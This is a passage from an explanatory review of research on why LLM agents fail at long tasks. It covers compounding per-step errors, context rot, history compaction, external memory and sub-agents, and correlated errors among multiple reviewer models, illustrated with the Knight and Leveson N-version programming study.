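| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, so its figures are only rough estimates. Because a model could add the numbers in groups rather than one after another, the researchers repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split up this way. They again found that models needed written reasoning to get beyond the first few steps.

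These are all 2025 models, so the lengths in the table are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Sinha and colleagues also describe self-conditioning as a property of the models they tested rather than of the underlying architecture, so further training could remove it.

### Accuracy that falls faster than the formula predicts

A model can also have trouble sustaining a repetitive task within a single reply. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this with three tasks, each with only one right answer. In the simplest, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, going back to A after the last one. With a four-letter alphabet, ADBAA becomes BACBB. The others were adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics.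 To multiply these strings, the model applies a simple rule at each position and keeps track of an overall factor. The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted only if all of it was right.

With a constant error rate, the success rate for a string of length *N* would be *p*^*N*, which one can also write as exp(−β*N*). This did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell much more steeply. Hou and colleagues described the results with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

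success = exp(−β₀*N*α^(*N*−1)).

Here β₀ is roughly the error rate on a very short string, and the error rate per step is multiplied by α with each additional step in the task. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. Fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value near the lower end makes a large difference on long strings. The following example shows this for two models that both have a 50% chance of success at 100 steps.

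| Error rate per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Growing with length (α = 1.01, β₀ = 0.0026) | 81% | 50% | 2% |

The task length at which the success rate fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and the task. When models shifted letters in a 13-letter alphabet, this length was about 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4, 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55 for Grok 4 and 167 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at addition, where it reached 344 digits.

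Three other curves with two adjustable numbers fitted the data about as well as this formula, and one of them, the stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations. The stretched exponential is the same as the Weibull curve, but here success falls more steeply than a constant hazard would predict, whereas in Hamilton's fit to METR's data it fell more gently. The difference may well arise because METR's data mix easy and hard tasks, while two random strings of 50 letters are about equally hard.

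The experiment does not establish that models make more errors as an answer goes on. Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, so a model that made more errors near the end would look the same as one that did worse throughout whenever the string was long. They rule out limited context length as the main cause because the strings are far shorter than a context window. This shows that the models did not run out of room, but it does not rule out context rot, where accuracy falls as the context grows, even within the window. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the replies were about ten times as long as a single answer.

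Hou and colleagues also proposed a model from statistical physics, in which getting one position right or wrong influences every other position at random. A string of *N* positions has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of these influences grows roughly with the square of the length, and together they eventually overwhelm the tendency to answer correctly. The model produces the steep fall in accuracy only if the influence between two positions stays as strong in a long string as in a short one. The steep fall disappears with the scaling physicists normally use. The researchers therefore present the model as a description of the pattern and leave its cause open.

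Splitting a task into parts should help if longer tasks have a higher error rate per step, but not if the rate is constant, because the model still has to get the same number of steps right. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of Pauli operators in two parts and combined the results, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it often made mistakes when combining correct parts.

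### Which part of a step goes wrong

A single success rate can hide that a model stays much more accurate on some parts of a task than on others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking turned off. Each step brought a new record containing a four-character code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to write down how many records it had received so far, copy the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the token. If the code had appeared earlier, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

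The model never lost count in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps. Its error rate on the current record (the code and the sum) was between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every part of the run, although the uncertainty is large enough that the rate may have risen moderately. Only its recognition of duplicates clearly got worse. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, and repeating the test on a second machine gave almost the same result.

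The model made more errors in the second half mostly because the task had become harder. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it had not become worse at catching these. But some codes in the second half had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it missed 28 of those 160. It also reported duplicates that did not exist, once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when there were far more old codes to confuse with a new one.

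Self-conditioning does not seem to account for the rise either. Serval repeated the analysis using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, and the rise remained. But this left just five errors in the second half on each machine, and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data.

The model had kept a perfect count, but it lost count in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. Any effect on its handling of the current record was too small to detect. A list of the codes already seen had the same effect on the count, although it helped the model recognise duplicates. So adding information to an agent's input can improve one part of its work and damage another.

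Serval also tested whether the model would correct an error. Around step 100 of each run, he changed the count in the model's latest answer to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When he added a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

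Reminders also protected the count from the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, and in none when a reminder of the true count came before each record. Neutral filler of the same length did not help, and 19 runs failed with it. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four recovered and kept the right count to the end, and five never recovered.

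The reminders came from the experimenter's software, which always had the correct count. Ordinary code can easily keep a count in practice too, but tracking something like the current state of a half-finished repair is much harder. The experiment is also narrow, with one artificial task in French and, for most of the results, one small model. Larger Qwen3 models made far fewer errors in recognising duplicates.

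Serval's model could count for 400 steps, while the much larger Qwen3-32B could not reliably keep a running total for 15. Counting only continues a pattern by adding one to the previous answer, but a running total requires a lookup and a new sum at each step. The number of steps a model can manage therefore depends heavily on what each step involves, so a limit measured on one task can't be assumed to apply to another.

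### Repeated edits to the same document

Philippe Laban and his co-authors have run two studies closer to ordinary office work. The more recent one, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Its benchmark is called DELEGATE-52.

Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers used edits that can be reversed. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in order of date. If it does both jobs perfectly, the original document comes back. Any change in meaning is damage, which the researchers measured with a separate program for each field. The programs ignore harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg instead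 of 200 g in a recipe. Each run consisted of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

Three of the strongest models at the time lost an average of 25% of the content: 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for GPT-5.4. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the models preserved Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

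Most of the damage came from a few large mistakes, although the average makes it look like a steady series of small ones. Round trips that each lost at least 10% of the score accounted for about 80% of the total loss. The better models had large failures less often and later, but they were no better than the others at avoiding small errors. Their mistakes are probably also harder to notice, because the strongest models mostly changed content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it.

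Large failures don't become more frequent as a run goes on. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had one in the first round trip. If that risk had stayed constant, 49% of runs would have had at least one within ten round trips, but only 38% did. This is probably again because some cases are easier than others. Runs also repeated the same edits, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 edits and found that damage kept building up, though more slowly.

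Unlike the steps in an agent's work, each edit takes place in a new session. The model never sees its earlier replies, so errors carry over only through the document. The losses therefore show that errors can accumulate without self-conditioning on a long transcript.

An agent could also limit the damage in ways that these models could not, such as keeping the original to compare with the new version, changing only the lines that need changing, or running a test. But tools alone did not reduce the losses. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic scaffold that could read and write files and run code, the models lost about 6 percentage points more on average than without it. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points more, and it used code for a larger share of its edits than the older models did. The researchers point out that their scaffold was far from the best available. The edits were also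 unusually demanding, and many required reorganising the whole document, so a user who asks for 20 small corrections should expect to lose less than a quarter of the text.

### Instructions that arrive a piece at a time

The earlier study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A language model played the user and gave the model being tested at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over several turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

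The 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. Splitting the instruction accounted for little of this drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message. The models mainly became less reliable. Across ten runs of each conversation, a model's better attempts scored only 16% lower than with the whole instruction, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled.

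Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it even after new information had shown it to be wrong. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Thinking cured self-conditioning in the running-total task, but there a model can deal with each new word almost in isolation. In these conversations it has to combine information from every turn, and it may confuse its own earlier guesses with what the user asked for. The reasoning models also wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more guesses.

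When the researchers split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, the two models they tested (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) already did much worse with two, and adding more pieces made little further difference. This loss depended on whether a model had to start before it had all the instructions, so it does not build up step by step as *p*^*n* would suggest.

Agents usually receive their whole instruction at the start, so they avoid this problem. But they discover many of the relevant facts only as they work, and an agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis early in a repair has a similar problem. The agent can learn of its mistake from a failed test, whereas the simulated user never told the model that its answer was wrong.

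The conversation history itself also lowered GPT-4o's score. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one final message, and the model's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. The model scored 91% when it received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before them.

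## The context window and how much of it a model uses

An agent always has a history in its input, as GPT-4o did in the conversations that Laban and colleagues studied, and the history grows as the agent works. Larger context windows let agents keep more of it, but the size of a window is only the amount of text a model can accept, and a model can still use a long input badly.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how accurately models answer questions about a collection of documents. GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered 93% of questions correctly when the collection was 32,000 tokens long, but only 38% at 200,000 tokens. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, scored 43% at 32,000 tokens. Roig concludes that the advertised length of a context window is a poor guide to its usable length.

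A model's usable length, defined in the same way as a time horizon, is the longest input at which it still reaches a chosen accuracy. Qwen3 Next 80B, the model that held up best in Roig's tests, scored 94% at 32,000 tokens, 88% at 128,000 and 83% at 200,000. Its usable length is therefore between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens at 90% accuracy, and at least 200,000 at 80%.

### Why a long input might be harder to use

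One proposed cause is that attention has to cover more text. In each attention calculation, the weights on the earlier tokens add up to 1, so every extra token takes some of the weight from the others. If a relevant token gets 20,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one, it receives 71% of the total among 8,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 9% among 200,000. A model makes many such calculations at once and can learn to favour relevant text more strongly, so this dilution isn't inevitable.

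The position of text in the input may also matter. *Lost in the Middle*, an influential 2023 study, found that models overlook information in the middle of long inputs. Irrelevant text takes up space and can also mislead a model. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models lost accuracy when their input contained irrelevant, distracting or even meaningless content. In July 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, published *Context Rot*, which reported tests in which performance fell as inputs grew.

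Training is another possible cause. Most texts are far shorter than a million tokens, so a model probably sees few examples in which the next word depends on something hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. If this is the main problem, developers could reduce it by training on more long examples. Distractors would still be a problem for any model that can't tell what is relevant. Recent measurements mostly reflect the combined effect of these causes.

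### Questions about long documents and records

Roig generated documents from a database using fixed templates, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about things not in the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up. The study covered 35 open-weight models and processed 172 billion tokens, but only 26 of the models were tested with 128,000 tokens of context and 11 with 200,000.

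| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | – |

The median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points up to 128,000 tokens, but another 26 by 200,000, about the limit of its context window. At 200,000 tokens, every model invented answers to at least 10% of the questions about things that weren't in the text, and GLM 4.6 did so for about 70%.

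Part of the decline occurs because some questions require a model to count or compare facts across the whole collection, which takes more work when the collection has more documents. On these questions, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000. On questions about a single document, it fell from 93% to 82%. The smaller drop is the better estimate of the effect of length alone, because those questions require the same work at both lengths. Roig, who works for a company that sells AI software, tested no closed models.

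An agent's input consists mostly of tool output and its own earlier messages, which may be harder to use than documents. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on records of a guessing game that they had not played themselves. In the game, a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon, looks up candidates with a search tool, and learns after each wrong guess which attributes match. Each record was at least 32,000 tokens long, and the models answered questions such as how often a certain reply occurred or which Pokémon was still possible.

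Grok-4.1 kept an average score above 50 at 2 million tokens, and was the only model Fang and colleagues tested at that length. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, scoring below 30 and below 40 respectively at a million. Another version of the game replaced the names with codes such as "Item_84", so knowledge of Pokémon didn't help. In that version, almost every model scored close to zero when it had to work out the hidden item from all the clues.

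Fang and colleagues also estimated how much text a model has to go through to find and combine the evidence for one answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on four kinds of question, all with a 128,000-token record.

| Tool output in the record | Question is about | Text needed for an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | The game's replies | 536 tokens | 68% |
| Short | The game's replies | 2,044 tokens | 47% |
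| Short | The tool's output | 3,041 tokens | 36% |
| Long | The tool's output | 11,440 tokens | 25% |

Accuracy varied by a factor of nearly three even though the total length was fixed. Four averages are too few to establish a rule, especially since the questions also differed in other ways, but they are a strong reason not to infer a single usable context length from any one test.

The performance of models from 2026 also depends on the question. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in 9 of 12 kinds of task, but its accuracy dropped drastically as the questions got harder. Across models, the most common failure was running out of the tokens allowed for an answer before finishing the reasoning. When researchers gave Opus four times as many tokens on five questions where it had run out, it ran out again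 on some, and on others it wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

Giving a model more of the available text does not reliably help either. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) had models answer chemistry questions using a simulator that sometimes produces very long output. On the 37 questions with the longest output, letting the models see up to five times as much of it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 65% to 59% and raised GPT-5.1's from 35% to 43%. These changes amount to two or three questions, so the extra text had no clear effect on accuracy, although it more than doubled GPT-5.4's input.

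### The same task with more to read

The tests above gave the model all the information at once. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) instead had agents find the information with tools. In one of its 15 tasks, the agent looks for the dates of final exams on a course website and in emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the researchers can add courses, announcements, irrelevant messages and special cases such as courses without an exam. They measured the size of each version by the number of tokens an agent would need to read, which ranged from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a script checked the final result.

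| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75% | 39% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |

Five of the seven models scored above 70% on the smallest version, and none scored above 22% on the largest. The agents made some mistakes that Zeng and colleagues rarely saw with short inputs. One agent searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Others ignored an instruction to keep an existing file's column names.

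These look like symptoms of context rot, but larger versions of the tasks also contain more work. An agent that has to enter 40 exams instead of five has eight times as many chances to make a mistake. If every 8,000 tokens carried the same risk of failure, Claude's success rate would fall from 96% at 8,000 tokens to 0.96¹⁶, or 52%, at 128,000. It actually fell to 34%. But the same calculation gives 0.5% for GPT-5.2, which scored 39%. All the other models also did better than a constant risk would predict, probably because, whatever the size, they fail some of the 15 tasks and others are easy for them. LOCA-bench therefore can't show how much less reliably an agent handles each item as its input grows.

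Agents also made more tool calls as the environment grew to 96,000 tokens, so their runs had more steps as well as longer inputs. When a run exceeded a model's window, the scaffold cut the oldest text. This affected Claude, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, more than Gemini, which has a window of over a million. But Gemini and GPT-5.2 also declined steeply, so the cutting can't fully explain the decline.

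### Whether input length explains failures on long tasks

According to the context rot argument, agents fail on long tasks because their input grows as they work and models use long inputs less well.

The first premise holds for most agents. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one model on a set of software repairs. If that total counts the input again at every call, the average input was about 52,000 tokens. The second premise holds for nearly every model in these tests, although the loss can be small at 52,000 tokens and depends heavily on the question.

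Long runs also have more steps, more past errors and usually harder tasks, so their failures don't show that longer input is the cause. To test that, an experiment has to change the length of the input while keeping the rest the same. Sinha and colleagues came close by giving models an error-free history of 100 turns. Length alone made the models perform somewhat worse, though the effect was very small in the largest ones. Serval added irrelevant text without adding steps, and the small model he tested lost count in every run.

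Evidence from agents doing realistic work is less clear-cut. Xia and colleagues had four open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B, answer questions that require extensive searching on the web or in a fixed collection of documents, then sorted the failures by how each run ended. As runs grew longer, the agents more often gave up or gave an answer they had described as uncertain, long before their context windows were full. More than half of all runs by GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, ended this way. It also happened on questions that the same model usually answered correctly.

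Hard questions lead to long runs, so a run's length may reflect the difficulty of its question. To account for this, Xia and colleagues used a language model to label every step that made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with a larger share of these steps generally ended this way more often, as did longer runs among those with a similar share. The amount of text and the record of failure both seem to matter, but the comparison is still between different runs, and their questions can differ in ways that neither measure captures.

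### The argument that steps are to blame

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reaches the opposite conclusion to context rot, that agents fail because of the number of steps and that shortening the input makes matters worse. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four kinds of task, the model receives a series of operations, such as payments between accounts or edits to a string, and reports the final state. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

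- one per turn, with the full history in the input;
- one per turn, with only a summary of the current state and the most recent part of the history;
- all at once, in a single message.

Models did best with the full history. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened one, and 0.67 with the single message. Mittal argues that if long inputs were the problem, shortening the history should have slowed the decline.

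This inference fails if the shortened history lacked something the model needed. Mittal's own review of earlier research describes this condition as removing information the agent generated during the run, so the agent loses the support of its earlier reasoning. The comparison then combines the harm of losing information with any benefit of a shorter input, and shows only that the harm was greater. Putting all the operations in a single message doesn't separate the number of steps from input length either, because more operations still make the message longer.

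The inputs were also probably too short to show how context rot affects long tasks. Thirty-two brief operations likely total a few thousand tokens, while the steep losses in LOCA-bench appear at tens of thousands. Context rot could be negligible in Mittal's runs and still be severe in an agent that has worked for six hours.

In the fourth kind of task, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the ceiling at two links, but the table shows seven. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which succeeded 20% of the time at two links and 53% at four, and the smallest Llama model, which never succeeded. The other models include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5, all old or small by late 2026, so their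 failures within 16 steps are weak evidence about current agents, which often take more than 100.

Mittal reports a mean accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. A success rate of 42% at eight steps requires an accuracy of 0.897 per step, and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986, so no single rate gives both. The projections could be averages over many combinations of model and task, in which case they would not describe any actual agent. Combinations with almost perfect accuracy would then supply nearly all the successes at 100 steps, which is the same effect that makes METR's curve decline gently when it mixes easy and hard tasks.

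Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and took this as a sign that the risk of error rises. But a wrong account balance stays wrong until something corrects it, so accuracy would fall even if the model never became more likely to make a new mistake. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only whether each update was right given the previous total.

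The study gives good reason to be careful about cutting an agent's history, but these comparisons can't support its broader claim that context length is not what makes agents' performance decline.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction can be a better test, because a good summary shortens the input without discarding what the agent needs. It is also the usual remedy, and the main design choice is when to do it. A scaffold can wait until the window is almost full, which avoids unnecessary summaries but leaves the model working with a long history until then. It can compact at fixed intervals, which keeps the input shorter but may interrupt the agent partway through its reasoning. It can also let the agent decide when to compact.

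Summarizing an agent's context at the wrong time can remove facts it still needs. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent had to identify a mushroom from several clues and had already confirmed facts that pointed to the Medusa mushroom. A summary made at a fixed interval left out those facts, and the agent guessed a morel. Li and colleagues' method, SelfCompact, regularly asks the model whether this is a good time to compact, or summarize, its context. The instructions recommend doing so when the model has finished part of the task, and advise against it in the middle of a derivation or when the model is stuck.

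The tests ran three open models on three sets of search questions. The fixed methods took effect when the history filled 30% of the context window.

| What happens to the history | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the run ends if the window fills up) | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete all of it at 30% | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep only the last three turns at 30% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
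| Summarize it at 30% | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarize it when the model judges the time right | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

SelfCompact raised scores by 9 to 10 percentage points compared with no compaction, and roughly halved the cost per question because later calls had less text to process. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 5 to 9 points, which fits only one of the three sets. The gain depended on the instructions about timing. Without them, GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any point but scored 41.0%, about the same as with fixed intervals.

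SelfCompact also raised scores on competition mathematics by up to 18 points, but it used about two to six times as many tokens as the runs without compaction, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. It still beat compaction at fixed intervals in 11 of 12 comparisons that used similar numbers of tokens.

Summaries can also make answers worse. Li and colleagues tracked one small model's answers to mathematics problems through repeated summaries and found that 1,486 changed from wrong to right and 1,009 from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41% to 53%, but a scaffold could do this only if it already had the correct answers.

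Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of managing the history, and all seven beat leaving it alone. For Qwen3.5, average accuracy over three sets of questions rose from 54.4% to between 59.3% and 64.9%. For GLM-4.7, it rose from 51.8% to between 57.5% and 60.4%. The more detailed figures below, for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp with and without a summary at 32,000 tokens, help to explain these gains.

| | Full history | Summary at 32,000 tokens |
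|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.0% | 46.6% |
| Gave up, or gave an uncertain wrong answer | 53.4% | 2.4% |
| No answer before the limit of 100 turns | 0% | 38.0% |
| Average number of tool calls | 22 | 58 |

With the summary, the agent almost never gave up, and it searched more than twice as much. Most of the runs in which it would otherwise have given up reached the turn limit instead, and a smaller number ended in a correct answer. Compaction therefore helped mainly by keeping the agent working. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up least often, several ordinary runs per question could match or beat the best history-management method for the same number of tool calls.

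When Xia and colleagues told agents that had given up to continue, and left the history in place, the share of runs that ended with the agent giving up barely changed (from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp). Something in the history made the agents stop. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that an agent's accumulated input can itself cause failure. It doesn't establish that length is the cause, since a summary shortens the history but also removes most of the record of failed attempts. A reviewer that starts with a fresh input has neither the long history nor that record.

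Compaction made much less difference in LOCA-bench. At 128,000 tokens of material, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10.7% to 13.3% and Gemini 3 Flash from 21.3% to 24.0%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 38.7% to 36.0%. Each change amounts to two tasks out of 75. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, however, compaction took effect only at 200,000 tokens, and their runs without it averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so many runs would never have reached the threshold. Setting the threshold that high is close to waiting until the window is full, and it left most of the long input in place.

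Shortening the history seems to change the results of the strongest recent models only a little. *You don't need long context* (2026) restricted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 to small inputs with frequent compaction. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat its normal score at every setting, gaining 4.4 points at the best one. Opus gained up to 4.8 points and did worse only at the tightest setting, a limit of 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2. On 300 software repairs, the best setting added 1.7 points (five tasks) for Opus and 0.7 (two tasks) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best of several settings will look good partly by luck, so these gains could well be due to chance. But cutting the history to a few tens of thousands of tokens should have hurt these agents if they depended on all of it, as Mittal's result suggests. It also should have helped them much more at software repair if long inputs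 were the main reason they fail at it.

### Keeping information outside the input

A scaffold can store text outside the context window instead of summarizing it, and bring back only the parts that seem relevant. Fang and colleagues tested four such systems with Qwen3-30B on the records of the guessing game. One was standard retrieval, in which software splits the text into pieces and fetches those that most resemble the question. The others were A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, which organize stored information for agents. At most lengths, the model did better with the full record in its input than with any of the four systems. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind at longer lengths.

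The game is an unfavourable case for external memory. Every clue is needed to identify the hidden item, so losing one in ten can ruin the answer, and the tool output consists of structured lists, which memory systems handle badly. But *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with novels, testing 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about 103 books. When the book fitted in the context window, models given the whole text scored an average of 10.9 points higher than with a single round of retrieval, and 4.4 points higher than with repeated searches. Each search returned only three passages of 512 tokens, so a system that returned more text might have closed the gap.

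An agent that takes its own notes has to recognise what it will need later, and some strong models don't do this without training. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models read whole books a part at a time, and the scaffold removed earlier parts from the input. GPT-5.5 answered 13% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% when it had the book in its window. It never used the note-writing tool, so it kept nothing from the parts it had read, and most of its answers were also in the wrong format. A much smaller model trained to take notes reached 68% with an input of at most 20,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 74%, with the entire book in its window.

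Code can keep bulky text out of the input. In LOCA-bench, the most effective method let the model write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result. Such a program can also go through every page of a catalogue instead of stopping after the first 100 products. At 128,000 tokens, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 39% to 49% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 34% to 40%, or to 49% with Anthropic's own version of the method.

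Scaffolds can also divide the text among sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a separate input and report back. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sub-agents scored above 76% on questions about texts of up to 4 million tokens, with no steady decline as the texts got longer, though each length had only about 15 questions. The benefit depends on how well the main agent delegates. In the study by Xia and colleagues, sub-agents were the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent scaffold, its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 34% to 27%. It had started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, then did the work itself with an even longer input and made up some details.

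## When two models make the same mistake

Even a reviewer that starts with a fresh input may make the same mistakes as the agent. Votes, debates and reviews can remove an error only if at least one model gets right what another got wrong. How often that happens depends on how independent the models' errors are.

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose two models each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second model misses 20% of the faults the first missed. If their errors are positively correlated, it misses more than 20% of them.

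### Three reviewers and the faults that none of them can see

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a program. If they miss faults independently, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of the faults are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% of all faults, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the share of faults missed by all three is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

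| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal whether they share a blind spot, because each misses 20% of errors either way. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and someone correctly repairs every error the reviewers find, its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 8,700 with independent reviewers, but only to about 680 if they share the blind spot.

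Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If a share π of items defeats every model, and each of *m* models fails independently on the rest with probability α, all of them fail on

π + (1 − π)α^*m*.

Adding models reduces the second term but leaves π unchanged.

Researchers often report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items. For any two reviewers with the shared blind spot, the correlation is 0.44. Chen shows that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a larger group fails together. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults and the correlation between every two is 0.44, the share of faults that all three miss could be anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1%.

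### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The method's expected reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

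Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. On two tests, eight versions failed.

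Versions written at different universities also failed together. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer mistakenly checked for only one of these values.

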